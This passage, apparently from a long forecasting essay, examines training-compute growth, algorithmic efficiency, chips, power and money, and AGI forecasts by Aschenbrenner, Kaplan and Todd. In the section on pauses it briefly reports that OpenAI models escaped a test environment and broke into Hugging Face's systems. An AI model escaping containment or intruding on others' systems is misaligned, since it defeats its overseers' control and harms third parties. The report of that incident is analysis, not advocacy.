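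The 3x rate suits a forecast of loss, and the 6x rate a forecast of average test scores. MIRI's rate is useful for predicting when cheaper models will match today's best, but the footnote's forecast is about the most capable models, so multiplying the projected compute by 16 or 60 for each year would be a mistake. *The least understood driver of AI progress* also gives its author's personal guess of about 10x a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% range from 2x to 50x. The author thinks better data is at least as likely an explanation as new algorithms.

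### Algorithms that work better at scale

These estimates all assume that a better method gives the same benefit at every amount of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption by looking for the individual innovations behind the 22,000x gain. They trained small language models, changing one component at a time, and found that most changes saved less than half the compute. The savings also overlapped, so all the changes together made the best small model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the standard design before the transformer, rather than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for methods they had not tested still left the total below 100x.

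Much of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew as the models improved. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to get within 3.4 nats of the estimated irreducible loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5 nats.

When two designs have different scaling exponents, the advantage of one over the other changes with compute. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^(−a) for the old design and as C^(−b) for the new one, with b larger than a. To match the new design trained with compute C, the old design needs compute that grows as C^(b/a), so the new design's advantage grows as C^(b/a − 1). If b is 20% larger than a, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 1.6, even without further inventions.

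Switching from Kaplan and colleagues' split of compute to Hoffmann and colleagues' also helps more at larger scales, for a different reason. The old rule puts too much of each increase in compute into model size, so its models become increasingly oversized.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023. At that scale, they estimated gains of 352x from the transformer, 3.7x from the better split and 2.6x from everything else, for a total of about 3,360x since 2012, or 2.1x a year. The transformer and the better split, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88% of the total, measured in OOMs. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would be only about 20x. The extrapolation spans about five OOMs, since the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP.

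GPT-2, GPT-3 and Claude are all transformers, so neither of the footnote's jumps includes a gain from replacing the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues also found that, as compute grew, a modern transformer improved at almost the same rate as one with older components. That leaves three main candidates for better pretraining between GPT-3 and the best models of 2023: a better split of compute, better text, which they put at up to 3x, and mixture of experts, at about 2x. (A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, while a "dense" model uses all of them.) If a developer used all three and the gains did not overlap, they would multiply to about 22x. This is probably too high for a comparison with GPT-3, whose split was better than the old rule's, but it is not negligible beside the footnote's 50x for compute.

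### Dividing the credit

When a method works better at scale, there is no single correct way to divide credit between the method and the compute. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. How much progress these models show depends on the baseline. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow relative to dense transformers, because they are always twice as efficient as dense transformers.

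In an article of November 2026, Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how the choice of method affects a company's estimate. The company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another, with better algorithms, with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. To match the new model, the old algorithms would need 10²⁶ FLOP, so effective compute has risen tenfold. The company can divide this gain in two ways:

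- **At the new scale:** The old algorithms would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match what the new ones do with 3 × 10²⁵. The algorithms get credit for 3.3x and compute for the remaining 3x.
- **At the old scale:** With only 10²⁵ FLOP, the new algorithms do as well as the old ones would with 2.5 × 10²⁵. The algorithms get credit for 2.5x, which leaves 4x for the increase in compute.

Davidson wanted to know whether AI systems that improve their own software could progress very quickly without more compute, and he considers the old scale the right one for that question. He guesses that companies compare their algorithms every few months, so the choice of scale makes little difference to them. The footnote's jumps cover much longer periods. Compute grew by 4.1 OOMs from GPT-2 to the best models of 2023, so scale-dependent methods could make it much harder to separate compute's contribution from that of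 algorithms.

The same difficulty affects post-training. Chain-of-thought prompting usually helps large models more than small ones, so its benefit in 2023 depended partly on earlier growth in compute. *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that RLHF would plausibly also have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. This is doubtful, at least when models are judged by raters' preferences, because the tuned InstructGPT model that beat GPT-3 was slightly smaller than GPT-2.

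### Consequences for the footnote's forecast

Anthropic underestimated how much effective compute would grow because it left out algorithmic progress. If better methods multiply effective compute by 3 each year, they multiply it by 243 in five years, or 2.4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Together with the projected thousandfold increase in compute, that makes a 243,000-fold increase in effective compute, or 5.4 OOMs. Methods would add 1.6 OOMs at Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 2.1x a year, and 3.9 OOMs at 6x.

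Methods were also improving during the earlier jumps, so it would be misleading to compare their compute alone with 5.4 OOMs of effective compute. The next table applies the 3x rate to all three steps, counting from the announcements of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and from the footnote's publication.

| Step | Years | OOMs from compute | OOMs from better methods | OOMs of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
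| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 1.25 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| GPT-3 to the best models of 2023 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Best models of 2023 to the largest models of 2028 | 5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 |

With algorithmic progress included, the projected jump is about 1.8 times as large as either earlier one. In compute alone, it is also 1.8 times as large as the jump from GPT-3 to Claude, but only 1.25 times as large as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The 3x rate of algorithmic progress is probably too high for that first jump, since GPT-3 used nearly the same methods as GPT-2, and a lower rate would make the projected jump look even larger compared with it.

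The opposite error is to credit compute with past gains that came from elsewhere. Suppose that the jump from GPT-3 to Claude was worth 100 points on some scale of ability, and that ability rises by a fixed amount with each OOM of compute. One forecaster credits all 100 points to the 50x increase in compute. Another credits 50 points to compute and 50 to better methods and post-training. They agree about the past but not about the next five years:

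| Assumption about the next five years | All of the past gain from compute | Half of the past gain from compute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 1000x, and nothing else improves | 177 points | 88 points |
| Compute grows 1000x, and other sources add points at the old yearly rate | 177 points | 177 points |
| Compute stays the same, and other sources add points at the old yearly rate | 0 points | 88 points |

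If only compute improves, the first forecaster expects a jump much larger than the last one and the second expects a slightly smaller one. If every source keeps improving at its old pace, they make the same forecast, because compute growth in the footnote is about 0.6 OOMs a year both before and after 2023. The split therefore matters most when one source speeds up or slows down.

Post-training is the source of progress most likely to change pace. Developers can turn a text predictor into an assistant only once, so a forecaster who expects another gain of that size has to assume developers will find new methods that help as much. One candidate is the training used for reasoning models since 2024.

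## Whether training compute grows a thousandfold in five years

Anthropic's figures imply that the compute used to train the largest models would rise from about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023 to 1.6 × 10²⁸ in March 2028. Developers were close to this pace in mid-2025, but public estimates are scarce after that. The 2028 figure looks physically possible, but it is less certain that a company will want to use so much of its compute on one model.

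### The schedule and the models so far

This schedule of about 4x a year is much slower than the trend Amodei and Hernandez found, but close to a later estimate. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that training compute for frontier models, the most advanced of their time, grew 4x to 5x a year from 2010 to 2024. At 5x a year, a thousandfold increase takes 4.3 years.

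When developers don't publish a model's training compute, outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000 H100s for 72 days, according to Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* At full 16-bit speed, the chips would have done 10²⁶ operations in that time. Training took 4 × 10²⁵ operations, so the chips averaged about 40% of full speed.

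| Date | Compute on schedule (FLOP) | Largest runs with a public estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | About 5 × 10²⁵ |
| February 2025 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | GPT-4.5, about 2 × 10²⁶ |
| July 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶ |
| September 2026 | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | – |
| December 2026 | 2.8 × 10²⁷ | – |
| March 2028 | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | – |

The largest runs had only half the scheduled compute in mid-2024, but they caught up the following year. The figure for GPT-4.5 multiplies Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 by the tenfold increase in pretraining that tmychow gives in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*. xAI's Grok 4 had about 32 times the footnote's 2023 figure, compared with the scheduled 25 times. It would be exactly on schedule if the count began from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead.

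The Grok 4 estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI put the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that would rent enough H100 time for 3 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, depending on the numerical precision used in training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* mentions suggestions that an xAI run had reached 10²⁷ FLOP, but describes them as dubious and cites other estimates nearer 10²⁶.

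Much less is known about training compute in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models after early 2025 are limited, and the table has no reliable entry for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini 4. OpenAI has described the hardware for Astra, which it released in September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), this was OpenAI's largest training run ever and used more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas.

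These were Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. At 40% of full speed, 100,000 of them would do 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months with 16-bit numbers, or 3 × 10²⁷ in six months with 8-bit numbers. An unofficial profile of the model, *GPT 6*, dates its pretraining to about January through July 2026. The schedule's 2 × 10²⁷ is within this range, but so are runs less than half that size.

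### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI thinks GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The reason was a new kind of post-training in which developers, from about September 2024, used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering.

Until then, pretraining had typically used 100 times as much compute as post-training, so tripling post-training added only about 2% to the total. Epoch AI estimates that, with the new methods, tripling post-training helped at least as much as tripling pretraining. A developer could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could match what had previously taken $200 million and $2 million. The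 estimate is based on limited data and varies by benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But larger models make the necessary experiments slower and more expensive, and good post-training data takes time to collect. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors, particularly Anthropic, whose models were better at coding. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

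Savings of this kind can't continue for long. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months, and further increases would then add substantially to the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI's description of Astra supports that prediction.

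The episode also shows that the largest models are not necessarily the best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, which is about a ninth of the amount needed to be on schedule by September 2025. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more, but did not clearly beat the best models from other companies. Anthropic's projection was about the largest models, so it could come true even if the most capable models use much less compute.

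### Chips and electricity

In its 2024 report, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each of several limits would allow by 2030:

| Limit | Largest possible run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Supply of chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside and between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

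Taking the limits together, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, limited first by power and then by chips. If Anthropic's schedule continued at the same rate, it would reach that amount in early 2030.

The same method can estimate the power needed for a 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP run in 2028. Such a run would use almost 400 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, whose 16,000 H100s needed 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI expected chips to become 28% more energy-efficient and training runs 20% longer each year. Over four years, these changes would reduce the power needed by factors of 2.7 and 2.1, and switching to 8-bit numbers would halve it again. The run would therefore need about 35 times Llama's power, or just under 1 gigawatt (GW), for five months. That is about as much power as a very large aluminium smelter needs.

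The run would also take about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, meaning chips of any kind with the combined peak speed of 1.5 million H100s. A single site may have that many in time. Epoch AI, which tracks the largest data centres, finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It projected 1.1 million H100-equivalents for xAI's Colossus 2 from July 2026, 2.0 million for Google's Goodnight site from October 2027 and 3.7 million for Meta's Hyperion from January 2028. A five-month run that started at Goodnight in October 2027 would finish just before the footnote's five years are up.

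That leaves no room for delay. Even if Goodnight met the earlier projection, it would have to grow eightfold between August 2026 and October 2027. Developers would also have to use 8-bit numbers throughout. With 16-bit numbers, the run would need 3 million H100-equivalents and probably wouldn't finish until after March 2028.

Developers can also spread a run over several sites. OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5 because no single cluster had enough compute, its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said in a discussion quoted in *GPT 4.5*. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in total, enough in theory to complete the 2028 run in five months.

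The worldwide supply of chips has grown faster than the 2030 forecast required. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take almost 20 million H100-equivalents, so the world would need 100 million if one company could get a fifth of them. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6x in a year. At that rate, the total would pass 100 million during 2027.

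In 2024 the bottlenecks in chip production were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to the processor. By May 2026, memory made up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Electricity supply is harder to speed up with money, because new transmission lines take about ten years in the United States and new power plants recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection. Companies can avoid some of this delay by building gas or solar plants beside their data centres. Epoch AI estimated that paying for all the necessary power would add about 40% to the cost of the chips by 2030. So far, power has kept up. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI's older data on AI supercomputers showed a doubling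 every year.

### Money

A run that needs 1 GW for five months would use equipment worth tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes recent financing for Anthropic, with $34.5 billion of loans for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips (TPUs) and another $15.2 billion for data centres with 1.43 GW of capacity. The equipment lasts for years, so any one run accounts for only part of this cost.

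Anthropic announced the expansion in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Outside investors could lend so much because Anthropic committed to long leases and larger companies took on part of the risk. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, backs $30 billion of the loans. Google would cover part of the losses if the company renting the data centres stopped paying. Lenders charged 5.75% interest on most of the chip debt but 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom did not back and that would be repaid last.

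Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the first limit on compute growth in the near term. The case shows that investors will lend on this scale, but the arrangement depends on suppliers who profit from selling more chips, and it would be harder to repeat if AI revenue stopped growing. In 2024 Epoch AI suggested that investors might be persuaded to fund larger runs if a model such as GPT-5 earned more than $20 billion in its first year. OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $25 billion by February 2026, and Anthropic's had passed $47 billion by May.

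Company spending is growing fast enough to support a thousandfold increase in training compute over five years. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that spending on compute and infrastructure is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so spending growth of 3x to 4x would normally buy 4x to 5x as much compute. In 2026, however, strong demand raised the price of a chip-hour by about 30%.

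### Text

The corrected Chinchilla formula gives about 190 trillion tokens as the ideal amount of training text for a 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP model, more than ten times the size of the largest datasets known in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens once duplicates are removed, but much of this is poor quality. FineWeb, a public dataset made from web pages, retains about 15% of its raw text. If a developer kept the same share of the whole indexed web, 75 trillion tokens would remain, and training would take about two and a half passes through them. Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text for up to four passes is almost as good as using fresh text.

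A developer limited to existing collections such as Common Crawl would have much less data. These collections hold about 100 trillion tokens, and the same filter would leave 15 trillion, so training would take about 13 passes over the filtered data.

Images and video might add the equivalent of 400 trillion tokens, though how much they would improve a model's reasoning is uncertain. Developers can also have models write training text, which works best when a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI guesses that generating high-quality text for a whole run would take about as much compute as the training itself. In that case, a developer with a thousand times as much compute would use half of it to generate data.

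A shortage of text is therefore unlikely to prevent the 2028 run, but it becomes a more serious limit soon afterwards. Training once on the entire indexed web, unfiltered, would support a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which the schedule reaches in 2029.

### The length of a training run

Developers could also make up for a shortage of chips by training for longer. Epoch AI thinks runs of more than a year are unlikely, because by then a company would want to start again with better methods. Its 2024 report assumes runs of two to nine months.

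Adding chips shortens a training run only up to a point. A model processes its training text in batches, and each batch can start only after the previous one has updated the parameters. More chips allow larger batches, but beyond a certain size a larger batch barely improves the update. The time signals take to travel through the model's layers and between chips then sets a minimum length for the run.

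This minimum is not yet a problem at 10²⁸ FLOP, but the related difficulty of moving data may limit training sooner. In *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, Epoch AI finds that it does so beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, only slightly more than the footnote's 2028 figure, although much larger batches might get around this.

Distance between data centres matters less. Epoch AI considered a 16-trillion-parameter model trained at sites around the United States and connected through a single network switch of a type available in 2024. Each exchange of updates would take about five seconds. A run of 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP would still fit into 300 days, and companies can install many switches rather than one.

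### How companies divide their compute

A company's total compute can grow much faster or slower than the compute in its largest training run, because experiments and serving users take much of the total and the share left for final training runs can change from year to year. Epoch AI estimated in an earlier study that training, experiments and serving users each took about a third of AI's electricity.

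A final training run can use a small share of a lab's compute budget. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 cost less than a tenth of that, slightly under Grok 4's $500 million. In 2025 the research budget rose to a projected $9 billion, although GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's. A final run can also grow faster than a lab's total compute. Astra's 100,000 chips, or 250,000 H100-equivalents, came to about 15% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. If OpenAI had used 60%, the run could have been four times as large, which is a year's growth on the thousandfold schedule.

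PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports plans to bring 400,000 of the chips online. If OpenAI used all of them for one run as long as Astra's, that would be another fourfold increase. But it might use many of them to serve customers. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for models' output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the industry can't meet full demand even with nearly $700 billion of investment planned for the year. Under these conditions, a larger training run means turning away paying customers.

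Reinforcement learning also makes training compute harder to define. Because the model has to attempt huge numbers of problems, much of the computation is the same as when it serves users. When a small model is distilled from a large one, whether to count the large model's training towards the small one's total is a matter of convention, and estimates can vary greatly depending on that choice.

### Growth after 2028, and pauses

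Training runs cannot outgrow the world's supply of chips for ever. These are the growth rates of the main series, with the time each would take to rise a thousandfold:

| Series | Growth per year | Years to 1000x |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier models, 2010–2024 | 4x to 5x | 4.3 to 5.0 |
| OpenAI's total computing power, 2023–2025 | About 4x | 5.0 |
| Computing power of the largest data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3x | 5.8 |
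| New computing capacity worldwide, since 2024 | 2.5x | 7.5 |

The last rate comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, and is down from about 6x in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than this by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI put their combined share at 15% to 20% at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled, their share would reach about 80% after five years. After that, their compute could hardly grow faster than the total.

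At that point, compute growth of 4x a year would require investment in AI chips and data centres to more than double annually. That investment was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI's May 2026 article argues that such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy. Its earlier report, *AI in 2030*, was less cautious and judged that exponential growth would likely continue until 2030. *Slowdown After 2028* goes further than the article and forecasts that compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that an increase like that of the six years after ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years. Both warnings mainly concern the years after the footnote's thousandfold increase is due, so they matter more for its ten-year estimate, which runs to 2033.

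Companies may also stop training for reasons other than supply. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning from 14 to 28 August 2026, according to *GPT 6*. A month earlier, the public had learned that OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also delayed Astra's release to test it further, because the model might be capable of serious cyberattacks. If training compute is scheduled to grow 4x a year, a two-week pause would leave the largest run only about 5% below its scheduled size, and a six-month pause would leave it at half. However, data centres would continue to grow during a pause, so a company could catch up afterwards by using more chips.

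## Forecasts that count on another jump of the same size

A forecast of AGI requires both a forecast of compute and a judgment about how far the models still have to go. Anthropic's staff made that judgment by intuition in the footnote, and later forecasters tried to be more explicit. They take a past jump that was clearly large, measure it in OOMs of effective compute, and work out when current trends will add the same number again. Then they judge what a model that much better could do.

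### Counting OOMs to 2027

The best-known forecast of this kind is *From GPT-4 to AGI*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024 as the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He defines AGI as a system that could fully take over the job of an AI researcher or engineer, and calls its arrival by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He allows that robotics may take longer. Elsewhere in the chapter he makes the much broader claim that such systems could automate basically all jobs that people can do remotely.

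Aschenbrenner starts from the jump between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and counts what produced it and what should follow:

| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 OOMs very likely, 3 plausible |
| Better algorithms | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute in total | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
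| "Unhobbling" | From text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to something like a remote colleague |

He takes the past compute figures from Epoch AI and extends two long-run trends, the growth of training compute and the gain from better algorithms. Each adds about half an order of magnitude a year, and for algorithms he uses much the same 3x a year as Ho and colleagues. Together the two trends multiply effective compute by about ten each year. He calculates that if training GPT-4 took three months, a leading company in 2027 could train an equally good model in about a minute.

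The two trends give 4 OOMs over the four years Aschenbrenner names, or almost 5 over the 4.8 years from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027. His best guess therefore depends either on the longer period or on 3 OOMs of compute, which he calls only plausible and expected to require a cluster of chips costing over $100 billion. GPT-2 to GPT-4 took 4.1 years, so even on his best guess, the next jump would be about the same size but slightly slower.

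His estimate for GPT-2, 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, is about three times the figure implied by Anthropic's 250x. With Anthropic's figure, the earlier jump would be half an order of magnitude larger, and so harder to match by 2027.

### Unhobbling

Aschenbrenner's third source of progress is "unhobbling", which means removing obvious limits that stop a model from using abilities it already has. His examples include reinforcement learning from human feedback, chain-of-thought prompting, and scaffolding, which is software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and check its work. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that the base version of GPT-4 completed 5% of its test tasks. The version OpenAI released completed 20%, and better post-training, tools and scaffolding later raised this to nearly 40%. Aschenbrenner does not add such gains to his total because he has no common unit for them, but he thinks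 they are at least roughly as large as the gains from compute or algorithms.

He expected models to overcome three more limits by 2027. They would take in the background that a new employee picks up in the first weeks of a job. They would operate a computer as people do, with email, video calls and ordinary software. They would also think for much longer. He estimated that a model in 2024 could usefully write hundreds of tokens of reasoning, which he compared to a few minutes of human thought, and that millions of tokens would correspond to months.

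He uses a result about the board game Hex to estimate the value of longer thinking in OOMs. Jones found in 2021 that 1.2 OOMs of extra compute during play could replace 1 OOM of training compute. If language models behaved the same way, 4 OOMs of extra thinking would be worth about 3 OOMs of training compute, roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the result is a weak guide to open-ended work.

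The 2027 date depends on both five more OOMs and unhobbling. Without unhobbling, the extra OOMs would produce what Aschenbrenner calls an expert chatbot, which would not meet his definition of AGI.

He also gives reasons the forecast could fail. Leading models had already been trained on much of the usable web. Meta's Llama 3 used over 15 trillion tokens, and Common Crawl has only about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. He sees "a very real chance" that progress will level off despite the investment unless companies find ways for models to learn more from less text. He guesses that they will, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo, a Go program that first imitated human games and then improved by playing against itself. He warns that unhobbling may disappoint or the trends may break, but adds that a breakthrough could bring AGI sooner.

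Aschenbrenner calls the error bars "large" but gives no probability for any of these outcomes. In the same chapter he writes that "we are on course for AGI by 2027", so readers can reach quite different conclusions about how confident he is.

### The school-age ranking

Aschenbrenner compares the models to children of different ages. GPT-2 was like a preschooler, able to string together a few plausible sentences but barely count to five. GPT-3 was like an elementary schooler, able to write simple poems and do very basic arithmetic. GPT-4 was like a smart high-schooler. It could write and debug code, and it beat most teenagers on high-school exams. He expects another jump of that size to produce models that outperform people with PhDs.

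If a preschooler is 4 and a smart high-schooler is 17, the models advanced 13 years in about 5 OOMs, or 2.6 years per OOM. At that rate, another 5 OOMs would take them to about 30, the age of a researcher with a doctorate and a little experience.

This calculation assumes that equal steps in the logarithm of compute produce equal steps in ability, which can't be tested with the three labels. An elementary schooler may be 6 or 11. If GPT-3 was like a 6-year-old, models gained one year per order of magnitude of compute before GPT-3 and about 3.4 afterwards, so returns more than tripled. If it was like an 11-year-old, they gained 3.5 years before and about 1.8 afterwards, so returns halved. School ages rank the models but don't measure how far apart they are in ability. Someone who accepts all three labels could therefore expect the next jump to reach the level of a good undergraduate or to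 go well beyond any human expert.

Aschenbrenner replies in a footnote that task scores also follow consistent trends once one finds the right scale, and cites OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding performance. Ruan and colleagues found that general capability within a model family rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, which also supports his claim. But neither result shows where an AI researcher belongs on the scale.

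The ranking also assumes that a model's skills rise together, as a child's roughly do, but GPT-4 was ahead of almost any teenager in some ways and behind a small child in others. A 17-year-old who could pass the bar exam could also remember last week and finish a project over several days. GPT-4 did well on the bar exam but badly on English literature, and Aschenbrenner himself notes that 2024 models had no long-term memory and could not work alone for a day.

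The most serious published objection is that the ranking leaves out learning. A preschooler can learn to use new tools and get along with other people, and can eventually learn enough to become an AI researcher. GPT-2 could do none of this, yet Aschenbrenner expects the automated researchers at the top of his scale to learn rapidly from experience. Critics also object to his explanation of GPT-4's failures. If most of them come from hobbling, the label "high-schooler" describes a model that nobody has built, and the real model's failures can't be evidence against the label. Finally, if AI research is fairly straightforward, as he believes, ten thousand copies of a smart high-schooler should already have been able to do some of it.

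The best reply is that models can learn, though differently from children. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro received a dictionary and grammar materials for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers that hardly appears online. It then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Aschenbrenner concedes that models had no equivalent of the way people turn such short-term learning into a lasting skill. He can also point out that unhobbling has worked before, since METR measured large gains from a single base model. His forecast requires models to do only one job, AI research, so it could come true even if they remained worse than children at many other things.

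This reply defends the forecast better than it defends the ranking. Past gains from unhobbling make further gains likely, but neither those gains nor the number of OOMs can show that the missing skills will arrive by 2027. In August 2026, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, still counted the gap between clean, well-defined tasks and messy real-world work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

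### Kaplan's talk to physicists

Jared Kaplan reached a similar date with much less calculation. On 5 June 2024 he gave a talk, *Human Level AI by 2030?*, at Strings 2024, a conference of theoretical physicists at CERN. In the abstract, he calls it plausible that AI systems will be better than people at theoretical physics research by the end of the decade. This standard is demanding but covers only one field, and Kaplan, himself a physicist, chose one his audience could judge.

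Kaplan argued that AI progress comes mainly from more resources, that scaling laws make it predictable, and that the largest systems were already approaching human level. The most expensive published training runs had cost around $100 million, and he saw room to spend 100 times more. Of the remaining obstacles, he thought images and video looked easy. Reasoning had been roughly his biggest doubt, but models had begun to manage it by writing out their steps. He also expected long-term planning to be easy, and thought the only real difficulty was getting models to notice and fix their mistakes. He guessed that AI systems learn perhaps 1,000 times less efficiently than people, but considered this irrelevant because what a system can do matters more than how it learned to do it.

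The slides offer an answer to the objection about learning, but it won't satisfy everyone. Inefficient learning matters little for skills with plenty of training data, but it matters much more for a job where every employer does things differently.

Kaplan thought the best argument against rapid progress was economic. If AI was about five years from automating knowledge work, he asked, shouldn't it already make up a much larger share of the economy? He gave no probability. In April 2025 he spoke again at the Perimeter Institute, a physics centre in Canada, under the title *Human Level AI by 2030*, which dropped the question mark from the earlier title.

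### Four drivers instead of one

Benjamin Todd published 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* in March 2025 and updated it in October 2026. He defines AGI as a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than people. His calculation resembles Aschenbrenner's. He estimates that training compute grows 4x a year and algorithms become 3x more efficient each year, so effective compute grows 12x a year. Effective compute rose about 300,000-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and he projects that companies could achieve a second increase of the same size, starting from GPT-4, by around 2028. About 1000x of this increase would be physical compute, the same multiple and nearly the same date as in Anthropic's footnote.

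Todd doesn't rely on that jump alone. He names four drivers of progress:

1. Larger pretraining runs.
2. Reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason, using problems whose answers a computer can check.
3. More time to think about each question.
4. Scaffolding that turns models into agents.

Todd expects all four drivers to continue until at least 2028. This makes his forecast less dependent on pretraining, whose growth he thinks has slowed somewhat because other uses of compute brought larger gains. But the drivers are not fully independent, because they all need more compute. Reinforcement learning already takes up most of training compute, so it can no longer grow much faster than the total. Todd also expects at least one new driver by 2030, since one has appeared every year or two, but that expectation can't be checked the way plans for data centres can.

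He extrapolates from measured results rather than from Aschenbrenner's comparisons with school ages. By September 2026, he writes, models could complete about 80% of METR's software and research tasks that take a skilled person three hours. If that length keeps doubling every four months, models will reach month-long tasks in about two years. He also extrapolates the revenue of frontier AI, which is about $100 billion a year and more than tripling annually. At that rate, it would reach roughly $10 trillion around 2030. He guesses that systems earning this much would be close to AGI, but acknowledges that the threshold is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

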